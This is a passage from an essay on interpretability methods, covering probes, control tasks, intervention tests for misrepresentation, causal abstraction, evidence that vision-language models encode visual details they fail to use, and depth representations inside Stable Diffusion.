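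Guessing would give about 50% on the arbitrary labels, so this probe has clearly learned to recognise many kinds of object and memorised a label for each. But its selectivity of seven points doesn't measure how much of its 92% accuracy on the real labels comes from distance, because memorising helps there only as far as the kind of object predicts how far away it is. Cups are usually near and doors are usually far, so perhaps 80% of the patches for each kind have that kind's more common label. In that case, a probe that had memorised the more common label for every kind and used nothing else would score 80%. Something else must then explain the other 12 points, and distance is a reasonable explanation. If the kind of object predicted the label 92% of the time, the probe could have the same selectivity without reading distance at all.

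Now suppose we shrink the probe and it scores 90% on the real labels and 58% on the arbitrary ones. Those scores are 2 and 27 points lower than before, so its selectivity rises to 32 points. This is much better evidence that something closely related to distance is easy to read from the activations.

The choice of test photographs also affects selectivity. Hewitt and Liang point out that on a control task a probe can do no better than chance on words it didn't see in training. If our test photographs showed only new kinds of object, the original probe would score about 50% on the arbitrary labels. If it still scored 92% on the real ones, its selectivity would rise to 42 points, although the probe had not changed.

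*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong. A small probe that relies on converging lines could be very selective on a depth task, because the lines don't help it predict labels assigned by coin toss.

A control task also tests only for the shortcut it was designed to isolate. A probe could predict depth from the kind of object, but it could also use position in the image, since the floor at the bottom of a photograph is usually nearer than whatever is at the top. A dense probe applies the same weights at every location, but it can still use position if the activations encode it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found position encoded in DINOv2's later layers, compressed into roughly two dimensions.

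*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for a similar shortcut in language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers insert them elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success partly from position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can beat it only by telling those states apart. All 50 main probes beat this second control. For a depth grid, we could likewise shuffle the measured distances at each patch position among photographs. The floor would still be near and the top of the image far, but the distances would no longer be tied to each particular room.

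Control tasks also assume that activations contain nothing that helps a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that gets its answers by prompting the language model itself. It scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested it was the most selective. One possible explanation is that each word keeps the same random label, so if the word's identity is easy to read from the activations, the probe can easily learn its label. The control score would then partly measure the network as well as the probe.

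### How much effort the answer takes

Voita and Titov measure how hard a probe has to work. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version of their method, she sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* possible labels and *t*<sub>1</sub> examples in the first block, the total is

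*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*(labels in block *i* + 1),

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A regular pattern that the probe picks up early makes the total short.

Suppose there are 1,000 patches with two possible labels, and the first block has 100 patches. Encoding the labels in that block takes 100 bits. If a probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of the other 900 patches, their labels take 67 bits, and the total is 167. If another probe gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6, they take 663 bits, and the total is 763. Both probes would have the same accuracy, because each would rank the correct label first every time.

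In ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%. But the arbitrary tags took 302,000 bits to send, while the real tags took 173,000. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. This version also removed units the probe didn't need, leaving 33 to 75 in each hidden layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the arbitrary ones.

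Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for small probes. They take the purpose of probing to be to estimate the mutual information between a property *T* and the activations *R*. A probe's average loss in bits, *H<sub>q</sub>*(*T*|*R*), can't be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, so

*I*(*T*, *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H<sub>q</sub>*(*T*|*R*).

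If "near" and "far" are equally common, *H*(*T*) is one bit. A small probe with a loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about the label, and a larger probe with a loss of 0.25 bits shows that they carry at least 0.75. The larger probe gives the better estimate, and on this view learning the task is no different from finding the information.

Pimentel and colleagues doubt the value of probing because of the same mathematics. Processing can't add information about a property, so no layer carries more than the input does. If different inputs always produce different activations, every layer carries exactly as much as the input. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

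They also compare a model's activations with a simpler function of them, such as a vector that identifies the word but ignores its context. For parts of speech, the language model BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than this baseline in only five of the 11 languages they tested. In vision, a comparable baseline would be the pixels of the image patch.

Pimentel and colleagues seem right about information, but states that merely carry information can't be mistaken, so estimating information better doesn't bring us closer to a correctness condition. Voita and Titov's measure is more relevant because it is sensitive to the format of the information. However, it measures how easily a probe learns to use that format, which may differ from how easily the network's later layers can use it.

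### What can the rest of the network use?

Baker and colleagues point out that a linear decoder builds in assumptions about which information matters and which format counts as usable. Retinal cells carry information about which object is in view, but the brain needs many further steps to put it in a format that a linear decoder can read.

For some systems the second assumption is clearly true. When developers freeze an encoder and attach a linear layer that outputs depth, that layer is the downstream system, so a linear probe tests exactly what the downstream system can do. But later layers inside a network are not linear. Harding notes some evidence that they decode information linearly anyway, but treats linearity as a working assumption that evidence about a particular model can overturn. One reason for caution is that a linear probe missed depth information in Qwen3-VL's last layer.

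Harding also distinguishes two purposes for a probe. It can stand in for the way later layers decode an activation, or it can help researchers find the layers where information is easiest to extract. A linear probe may be useful for the second purpose even if we believe the network decodes the information nonlinearly. For the first, we would want a probe that decodes activations in a similar way to the later layers, and probably several such probes. None of these probes would show that the network uses the information. Researchers test that with interventions.

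### Circles and regions

The case for linear probes is strongest if networks store each property along its own direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found exceptions. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations that wrap around, such as counting days forward from Saturday.

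A network might represent the days of the week, in order, as seven states evenly spaced around a circle. A linear probe for the category can identify every day correctly, because a straight line can separate any one of the points from the rest. But the probe treats the days as seven unrelated labels, so its accuracy is not evidence about their order. If the days are numbered from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, a linear probe trained to predict the number has a root-mean-square error of at least 1.16 days. The best fit predicts 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday, because they are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. The state determines the day exactly, so the error comes entirely from the probe. Hue and the orientation of an object also wrap around, so probes of a visual network could have the same problem. A linear probe could predict the sine and cosine of the angle instead,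 but the researcher would first have to suspect that the states form a circle.

A circle can also lead researchers to read contents into a model that it doesn't represent. The 2024 study reported that its circles respected a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether points between Monday and Tuesday stand for times of day in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a clock time moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, and a phrase like "very rainy" moved it about as far. In tens of thousands of web text excerpts ending in the name of a day, the states clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, researchers introduced the contents between those states by drawing a curve through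 the points.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes a different alternative to directions, in which the vision network DINOv2 builds each image patch's vector by adding several weighted averages, each over a few typical examples. One average might place the patch close to a typical rabbit among animals, and another close to brown among colours. A concept would then correspond to a bounded region of activation space. The idea rests partly on the architecture, since each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which can't lie outside the region those vectors enclose. The proposal is still a hypothesis, though the study found some signs of it, including that the vectors within an image form a connected, low-dimensional set even after position information is removed.

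If concepts are regions, a linear probe will misdescribe their edges. Its score for "rabbit" keeps rising as an activation moves along the probe's weights, so the highest scores go to activations far beyond any that the network produces. A linear probe can also miss a region that lies between others. Suppose near, middle and far surfaces are equally common and give a unit the values 1, 2 and 3. A linear probe for "middle" alone has only one threshold and can't score above 67%, the score it would get by always answering "no". But a linear probe that classifies surfaces into all three categories can be right every time, for instance with the scores 3 − 2*x* for "near", 0 for "middle" and 2*x* − 5 for "far". We would reach opposite conclusions about whether the network distinguishes middle distances depending on which probe we used, even though both are linear and use the same value.

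### A yes-or-no probe always answers yes or no

Every probe returns an answer in the format its designer chose. Ferreira and colleagues warn that any probe architecture imposes an assumption about structure, and the output format does too. One probe returned "far" for the door's vector (2, 1) and the other returned "five metres", but neither result shows whether the network sorts surfaces into two groups or measures their distance. If we train a probe to choose between "horse" and "cow" and then give it the network's representation of a bicycle, it will still assign at least one of the two animals a probability of 50% or more.

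A probe can give an intermediate probability because of the question it was trained on, even when the network's state encodes the relevant quantity exactly. Suppose a state encodes distance exactly, and a probe is trained to classify whether a surface is nearer than three metres. Let its log-odds for "yes" be 4(3 − *x*), where *x* is the encoded distance. At one metre, the probability of "yes" is almost 1. At 2.9 metres it is only 0.60, because the distance is close to the boundary that the researcher chose. Harding measures how much information a single activation carries, relative to a probe, by how certain the probe's prediction is. By that measure, the activation at 2.9 metres carries almost no information about whether the surface is nearer than three metres, even though the encoded distance determines the answer.

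We can sometimes detect that a probe has imposed its format by moving the boundary it is trained on. Suppose surfaces are spread evenly between one and five metres away, and that one state encodes distance while another only separates surfaces nearer than three metres from those farther away. A yes-or-no probe with its boundary at three metres scores 100% on both. With the boundary at two metres, a probe can still score 100% on the first state but at most 75% on the second, which is what it would get by classing every surface as farther than two metres. The same limit applies at four metres. So a researcher who trains only the three-metre probe can't tell which kind of state she has found, and the two have different correctness conditions. If the door is eight metres away and the first state encodes five, that state is wrong if its content is distance in metres. The second state puts the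 door beyond three metres, so it is right.

Even if probes succeeded at every boundary and every patch, the results would be a long list of propositions, each about a single place. Chalmers allows that the content of a map-like state may instead be a spatial structure. The list could match such a structure point by point, but it would be a list because the researchers asked one question at a time.

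## How can an error in the representation be told from an error elsewhere?

If a probe gives the distance to a door as five metres and the label says eight, the mismatch alone doesn't show where the error is. The annotator may have recorded the wrong distance, the probe may have misread a state that represents the distance correctly, or the state may represent it incorrectly. If the network then answers a question about the door incorrectly, the error may also be in the downstream system, the later layers that turn the state into an answer.

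Each kind of fault tends to leave different evidence:

| Where the fault lies | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Label | A new measurement of the scene agrees with the probe |
| Probe | Other successful probes read the true value from the same state |
| Representation | Shifting the state towards the truth improves the answer |
| Downstream system | Many kinds of probe read the true value from the state, but the answer is wrong |

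None of these signs is conclusive, and a single photograph can involve several faults.

### Removing a content and correcting it

Harding gives a test for each of the three criteria for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The tests apply to a task, meaning a finite set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The property being tested for has a finite set of labels, such as "near" and "far", and each input has a true probability distribution over them. For a door that is clearly far away, "far" has a probability of 1.

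Researchers can show that activations carry information about a property by training a successful probe. To test whether the model uses that information or misrepresents the property, they have to intervene on the activations, which is harder to do properly. They can calculate exactly what the later layers do to every number without learning how those layers decode distance, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. An intervention must have the intended effect on every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. Which probes are plausible is an open problem, though Harding suggests excluding any that are larger than necessary.

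The test for use is an *ablate* intervention, which makes the property harder to read from the activation. If *g* is a probe, *h*(*s*) the activation for input *s*, and *a* the intervention, then

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*))),

where *H* measures the uncertainty of the probe's prediction. For example, the intervention might lower the probability of "far" from 0.95 to 0.6, which raises the uncertainty from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. The network uses the information if its output then gets worse in the way we would expect. Harding illustrates this with a language model that has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but the intervention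 has evidently disturbed something else.

A *modify* intervention moves the probes' predictions closer to a chosen distribution *q*:

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*(*s*))).

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention that uses the true distribution as *q*. On Harding's counterfactual definition, an activation misrepresents a property if moving its reading towards the truth, with everything else fixed, would improve the output. As with use, we must be able to plausibly relate the improvement to the property.

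To keep everything else fixed, an intervention must satisfy the *control* condition, which requires that probes for other properties give almost the same predictions as before. Suppose an activation is (5, 1). One probe reads distance from the first number, which gives 5, and another reads brightness from the sum, which gives 6. If we correct the distance by changing only the first number to 8, the brightness reading rises to 9, so any improvement in the answer might come from the change in brightness. If we instead change the activation to (8, −2), the distance reading is 8 and the brightness reading stays at 6. But the network may never produce such an activation by itself, and the later layers may respond to it strangely.

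No one can control for every property or test every plausible probe, so Harding suggests training several probes for each property, choosing a generous but finite list of other properties to hold fixed, and comparing the side effects of an intervention with those of random changes of the same size. If distance and some other property are so closely correlated that no intervention separates them, Harding thinks it may be indeterminate which one the state represents.

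Existing interventions only approximate these conditions. Researchers often swap in the activation from another input, such as a photograph of the same corridor with the door farther away. Harding points out that this produces the intended content only if the network represents the other photograph correctly, which is the kind of thing we were trying to find out. Another method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Nonlinear probes may still succeed, and the method often removes too much. In our example, it would delete the first number and leave (0, 1), so the brightness reading would fall from 6 to 1. A third method changes the activation in small steps that reduce a probe's loss for the true label. Harding suggests adding a penalty for any change in the readings of other properties.

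The definition of misrepresentation can also count a state as wrong when it already favours the right label. Suppose a probe correctly favours "far", but with a probability of only 0.7. Raising the probability to 0.95 counts as a correct intervention because it reduces the divergence from the truth from 0.51 to 0.07 bits. If the model's answer then improves, the definition implies that the original state misrepresented the distance. In a similar experiment on depth in Qwen3-VL-8B, Zou and Marttinen strengthened a depth order that the probe had nearly always read correctly, and the model's answers improved. It seems more natural to say that the model made too little use of a correct state. We can avoid this problem by applying the test only when the probe's preferred label is wrong.

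### A thousand photographs

Suppose a network classifies the door in a photograph as near or far, and we have 1,000 labelled photographs. The reading from a probe on one layer differs from the label on 80 of them. For each of the 80, we shift the activation until the probe's reading matches the label, while keeping the readings for brightness and other properties nearly fixed, and then run the later layers. The network's answer changes from wrong to right on 30 photographs and doesn't improve on the other 50.

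The 30 cases are our best candidates for misrepresentation, but they still need checking, because with only two possible answers, almost any disturbance will sometimes produce the right one. The result would be fairly convincing if random shifts of the same size fixed only three of the 80, but it would mean little if they fixed 25.

Wrong labels could also account for some of the 30. Suppose an annotator recorded "far" for a near door that the network represented and described correctly. We would score the network's answer as an error. Shifting the state towards "far" would then make the answer match the label, and we would record this new error as an improvement. So we should measure the distances to the doors again before drawing any conclusion about the network.

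For the 50 photographs on which the answer didn't improve, it helps to know what the network answered before the intervention. If it was already right on 20 of them, the test couldn't have found an improvement on those 20. The state may have been correct and the probe wrong, or the state may have been wrong while later layers relied on other evidence, such as the door's size in the picture. Harding accepts that misrepresentation doesn't always harm performance. A finer measure of the output might reveal some cases where the state was wrong but the answer was right. If the correction raised the network's probability for the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9, the original state was probably making the wrong answer more likely.

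On the remaining 30, the answer was wrong both before and after the correction. There are several possible reasons:

- The later layers may read distance in a different way from the probe, so that our shift changed the probe's prediction but not what those layers use.
- Other parts of the network may carry the same information and cancel the change.
- The shift may have pushed the activation outside its usual range.
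- The state may have been wrong and the downstream system faulty as well, so that correcting the state was not enough.

We can narrow these down by deliberately making correct states wrong. If the later layers depend on the probe's direction, shifting the states of photographs the network gets right towards the false label should usually change its answer. If the answer changes on only 5% of them, we learn very little about the representation from failing to fix the 30 wrong answers. If it changes on 90%, the same shift can clearly affect the answer, and it becomes more likely that something else went wrong on those 30. Harding also suggests checking how an intervention changes the predictions we can read from the next few layers, because its effect may disappear before the final output.

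Suppose the network also answered wrongly on 60 of the 920 photographs where the probe agreed with the label. Those look like downstream errors, unless the probe had learned to compensate for a fault in the state. The network would then have given 120 wrong answers in total, and we would have direct evidence of misrepresentation for at most 30 of them. The probe's 8% error rate therefore does not estimate how often the network misrepresents distance, or how often misrepresentation causes a wrong answer.

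### What would a version for maps need?

Harding's framework uses a finite set of labels, which suits "near" and "far" but not a grid of distances. We could divide distance into eight labels, from one metre to eight, but the divergence would not reflect how close the labels are to one another. Suppose the door is eight metres away. A probe gives "one metre" a probability of 0.93 and each other label 0.01. After an intervention, it gives "seven metres" 0.93 and each other label 0.01. The true label has a probability of 0.01 both times, so the divergence from the truth stays at 6.6 bits, and moving the reading from one metre to seven does not count as a correction.

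A version for maps would replace the divergence with a distance *d* between layouts. If *m*(*s*) is the true layout of the scene and the probe *g* now returns a layout, a correct intervention must satisfy

*d*(*m*(*s*), *g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < *d*(*m*(*s*), *g*(*h*(*s*))).

If *d* is the absolute error in metres, moving the door's reading from one metre to seven reduces the error from seven to one, as it should. The control condition needs a similar change, requiring the readings of other graded properties to stay close to their old values.

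We would have to choose *d*, and the choice affects what counts as an improvement. In the earlier example of four surfaces, suppose an intervention changes a network's reading from A (2, 4, 6 and 8 metres) to B (1, 3, 2 and 4). The change improves the state if it represents metres, but makes it worse if it represents order.

The network's output can help us choose between the measures. A network that has to report distances should give better answers after this intervention, while one that has to say which of the two middle surfaces is nearer should go from right to wrong. Interventions that help by one measure and harm by another are therefore especially useful for finding out which measure fits the state. This would be an experimental counterpart to Shea's idea that the content is the one that best explains the system's success.

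The ablate test also needs revision, because a probe that outputs a single number for each patch gives no measure of uncertainty. Researchers could train a probe to predict a range of distances and try to widen the range. They could also replace a patch's reading with its average across many photographs, which would remove the information specific to this corridor.

"Everything else fixed" is harder to define for a map. Suppose the state puts the door at five metres and a chair at six. If we correct the door to eight metres, it moves from in front of the chair to behind it, and its relation to every other object changes too. If we had to hold all those relations fixed, we could not correct the door's position at all. We would have to hold fixed only the contents that don't depend on that position, such as the door's colour and the chair's distance.

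Harding's tests start from information, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers could also base tests on theories of structural correspondence. One such test would compare a change that preserves the relation between two values with one that alters it. Adding two metres to both the door's and the chair's readings leaves the difference between them unchanged, while adding two metres only to the door's reading reverses their order. If a network's answer to "which is closer?" stays the same after the first change but not after the second, its later layers probably use the relation between the two values. We would then have some reason to assess whether that relation is correct, and not just each distance separately.

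### Is the mistake part of the algorithm?

Harding's account of misrepresentation depends on a score for the output. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), content depends instead on the role a state plays in an algorithm that the network carries out. They describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables and rules that compute the value of each variable from the values of others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if we can translate the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's, and

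*τ*(Run(*L<sub>i</sub>*)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>).

Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the network after intervention *i*, *H* is the algorithm, *τ* translates states, and *ω* translates interventions. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly requires an explanation to match a network's activations at each layer, because two algorithms can produce the same outputs by different steps.

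In the main example, a child or a network is given two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the relation between the shapes, "same" or "different", also holds between the faces. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the shapes match, *B*<sub>1</sub>, and another for whether the faces match, *B*<sub>2</sub>, and then checks whether they are equal.

A simple network could implement *B*<sub>2</sub> with two units. If *x* and *y* are numbers that encode the two facial expressions, one unit computes *x* − *y*, the other computes *y* − *x*, and both replace negative results with zero. For two smiling faces (*x* = *y* = 1), both units are at zero. For a smile and a frown (*x* = 1, *y* = 0), the units are at 1 and 0. So equal values in the two units mean that the faces match. Trained networks are rarely organized this simply. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers found this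 algorithm in a trained network only after rotating the activation space, because no separate groups of units corresponded to the variables.

If both faces are smiling and we set *B*<sub>2</sub> to "different", *B*<sub>2</sub> is wrong, and the final answer will be wrong too as long as *B*<sub>1</sub> is right. But we caused that error. Suppose instead that a network makes a mistake by itself. Ten faces give 100 ordered pairs, and the network goes into its "same" state for the ten matching pairs and one pair that doesn't match. The algorithm with *B*<sub>2</sub> predicts the state correctly for 99 pairs. But we could define another variable that means "the faces match, or they are this particular pair". An algorithm with that variable predicts the state correctly for all 100 pairs, and under that algorithm the network made no mistake.

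This is the disjunction problem again, and interventions don't solve it, because both algorithms describe causes and the disjunctive one does so more accurately. Strictly speaking, the network implements only the disjunctive one. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an intermediate state can misrepresent only if we may sometimes prefer one abstraction to another that fits the network better. They suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. First, simple algorithms may generally be better guides to new cases. Second, the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it, so that the simple algorithm is an ideal the network moves towards.

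Prediction seems to be a less secure reason to prefer *B*<sub>2</sub> than correction is. If the network confuses only one pair, both algorithms make the same predictions about new faces. If it confuses faces whenever the photographs are dark, a variable that means "the faces match, or the photographs are dark" will predict its behaviour on new dark photographs better than *B*<sub>2</sub> does. A tendency to correct the error would favour *B*<sub>2</sub>, but a network whose weights no longer change may have no such tendency. For such a network, we would still need a standard from outside the causal analysis, such as the outcome that training rewarded.

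We also need some limit on how we translate between the network and the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which shows that any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, given unlimited freedom in the translation and some mild assumptions. If so, we could find a variable for almost any content. Most researchers allow only linear translations. Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition of implementation, but they don't think every implementation helps explain a network. An explanation should also help us predict the network's behavior on new inputs or after further training.

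### Right in the encoder, wrong in the answer

In vision-language models, researchers can compare the information in an image encoder's output with the whole model's answers. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hidden in plain sight* for several open-source models on six tasks, including depth estimation and matching points between pictures. The models did much worse than a direct readout of their own visual encoders, and often little better than chance. In one task, a model sees a marked point in one picture and has to choose the corresponding point in another from four options. In their illustration, a model chooses A, while a readout of its encoder gives the right answer, C.

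*Hidden in plain sight* tests three explanations for the gap. If visual information deteriorated on its way through the language model, probes on later layers should do worse, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder's own readout. To test whether the wording of the questions was the problem, the researchers trained one, five or ten extra vectors to place before the prompt. This helped a little, with almost no further gain after the first few vectors. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the language model, and the connection between them separately. Fine-tuning the language model improved answers the most, and also did the most to reduce the models' habit of favouring the same multiple-choice options as they did without a picture.

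This is good evidence that the encoder carries the information and that the language model is the main obstacle. It doesn't quite show that the model represented the scene correctly. On Harding's account, activations represent a property only if the system uses the information they carry, and near-chance answers are little evidence that it does. Fine-tuning may make the language model use information that it didn't use before. We could still call the encoder's state correct relative to a different downstream system, such as a depth readout that developers attach to it.

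Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, also compared models' answers with probes on the encoder, on the connection to the language model and on the language model's output. Comparing stages like this can show where performance drops, but not how many individual wrong answers come from each stage.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated that share directly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions like "What is the color of the traffic light?" about 6,074 photographs with annotated objects. They then separated wrong answers where the model had not encoded the necessary evidence from those where it had encoded the evidence but failed to use it.

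Their probe reads the vectors for image patches inside the language model, not in the image encoder. These vectors come before the question in the sequence, so they can't pick up information from its wording. The probe applies the language model's output layer to each patch vector, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. If a car is yellow, the score at a patch is the fraction of rival colour words that rank below "yellow", so four out of five gives 0.8. A simple classifier combines the scores from all layers, and another probe checks whether the model has located the car. Together, the probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen.

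The probes found evidence for both the object and the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the true share *μ* of errors with unused evidence:

*μ* ≥ 1 − *P*(no evidence found) / *P*(no evidence found after adding noise).

Both probabilities refer to the model's errors, and the noise covers only the object in question. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20 out of 100 errors, and in 50 after noise has made the object harder to see. The probe then reports "no evidence" half the time when evidence is weak. If it does so at least as often when evidence is missing, the 20 original reports mean that evidence was missing in at most 40 errors. In at least 60 of the 100 errors, the model therefore had evidence that it didn't use. With the real data, this lower bound was 77.5% for LLaVA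 and 61.0% for Qwen.

The bound assumes that the probe reports missing evidence at least as reliably as it reports evidence weakened by noise, which may not be true. Suppose the model has recognised a banana but encoded nothing about its colour. "Yellow" may still rank above the other colours because bananas are usually yellow, and the probe would then find evidence that isn't there. Noise might hide the banana as well as its colour, so the probe would do better on noisy pictures than on cases like this one. More generally, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that successful probes and interventions can overstate how much a model relies on a picture unless researchers also test it with the picture removed. Veikherman and colleagues did find the expected effect from strong noise. With 90% noise on the object, the probes found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's original errors, and the model's overall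 error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%.

They also intervened by making the words in the prompt attend more to the patches that showed the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence, and 12% of those in which they had not. We would expect this difference if the probes were detecting something real. But about three-quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained, and the corrections in the other group suggest either that the probes missed some evidence or that extra attention helps for other reasons. Extra attention also isn't a correct intervention in Harding's sense, because it gives the model more access to everything about the object, including its size and texture. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related method, which highlights the regions that deep layers attend to, improved accuracy in four model families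 without training.

Colour, material and shape suit this kind of study because each has a short list of labels that are also words. The probe can show that a patch supports "yellow" over "red", but not whether the model represents the exact shade slightly wrong. A similar estimate for depth would need a distance measure and a threshold for how accurate a state must be before we attribute an error to the rest of the model.

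Language models can also make up for weak visual states. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) studied three vision-language models with CLIP encoders and blocked parts of self-attention, through which patches exchange information. When the patch vectors contained less information about the rest of the picture, the language model could largely recover the lost performance. Studies that look only at wrong answers will miss such cases, so they can't measure how often a model's visual states are deficient.

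## How accurate is the spatial content found in vision models and image generators?

Researchers have found information about depth in the activations of both image generators and networks that process photographs. The best-known early case is Stable Diffusion, an open-source system that generates pictures from written prompts. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion's activations contain the layout of the scene it is generating.

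### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which starts as pure noise. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the latent and the system removes some of it. An autoencoder (a network that compresses and restores images) then turns the final latent into pixels. Chen and colleagues ran version 1.4, which was trained without explicit depth information, for 15 steps.

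The researchers generated 1,000 pictures and discarded any that were violent or sexual, visibly corrupted (about 10%), or without depth, such as black-and-white comic art. They labelled the rest with TRACER, a model that outlines the most eye-catching object in a picture, and dropped those in which it found no object. This left 617 pictures, 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them. MiDaS, a depth estimation model, supplied a depth map for each.

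Chen and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes, each with a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each of the 15 steps. One set predicted whether each location belonged to the main object or the background, and the other predicted depth. The layer with the lowest depth error had a grid of only 16 by 16 locations, so each location covered a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

They scored the object masks with the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the region the probe marks and *B* is the region TRACER marks,

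Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|).

The score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. If the probe marks 50 blocks, TRACER marks 40, and 36 of those are the same, the score is (2 × 36)/(50 + 40), or 0.8. The depth score is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the probe's map and MiDaS's map. It is in MiDaS's relative units, not metres.

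| Activations probed | Step | Dice (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion's network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| The same network with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| The autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The network's activations contained most of the layout by the fifth step, when the decoded image would still look mostly like noise to a person.

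To test whether the layout affects the picture, Chen and colleagues moved each object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same, adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe gave the new mask, and let the network finish the picture. Over 1,855 interventions, five for each test picture, the median Dice between the new mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46 between the new mask and the object in the original picture. The baseline is this high because a large object overlaps its old position. For example, a square 300 pixels wide, moved 100 pixels across and 100 down, has a Dice of 0.44 with the square in its old position.

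They also shifted whole depth maps, this time changing activations in the first three steps. The median depth error was 0.63, against 1.02 for the original pictures. They didn't compare these results with random changes of the same size, but a random change would be unlikely to move an object to a particular place.

### Accurate about what?

The depth error of 0.47 measures how far the probe's depth reading is from MiDaS's estimate for the finished picture. The picture was generated, so there was no real scene to measure, and the most natural target is the depth the picture appears to show. MiDaS's estimate substitutes for a careful viewer's judgment of that depth.

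MiDaS's depth estimates can be poor labels. If the prompt describes a mural of a corridor on a brick wall, the network's state might represent a flat wall while MiDaS estimates the depth of a real corridor. The probe's reading would then count as an error, even though it fits the prompt better than the label does.

MiDaS was trained on natural images, so discarding corrupted pictures made the labels more reliable. But it may also have removed some of the most informative cases, because the network may have formed a layout early in a distorted picture and then failed to render it.

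We could also judge accuracy against the prompt. If the prompt describes a dog in front of a car and the early state puts the car in front, we could shift the state towards the described order and see whether the picture improves. This would be a version of Harding's test for misrepresentation, with the prompt in place of the true scene. However, most prompts specify almost no distances.

### Descriptions and instructions

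Shea distinguishes descriptive from directive content. A descriptive representation is correct when the world matches it, while a directive one is satisfied when the condition it represents comes about. His example of a directive representation is a blueprint. If the builders put a door in the wrong wall, they have failed to follow the blueprint, but the blueprint isn't false. A surveyor's plan of the finished building, however, would be false if it showed a door in the wrong wall.

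For Shea, whether a state describes or directs depends on how it helps to explain the system's success at its task functions, not on whether inputs cause it or it causes outputs. If the state helps by bringing about a condition, it has the directive content "produce this condition". If it helps because the condition holds, and the explanation doesn't depend on the state having brought it about, it has the descriptive content that the condition holds.

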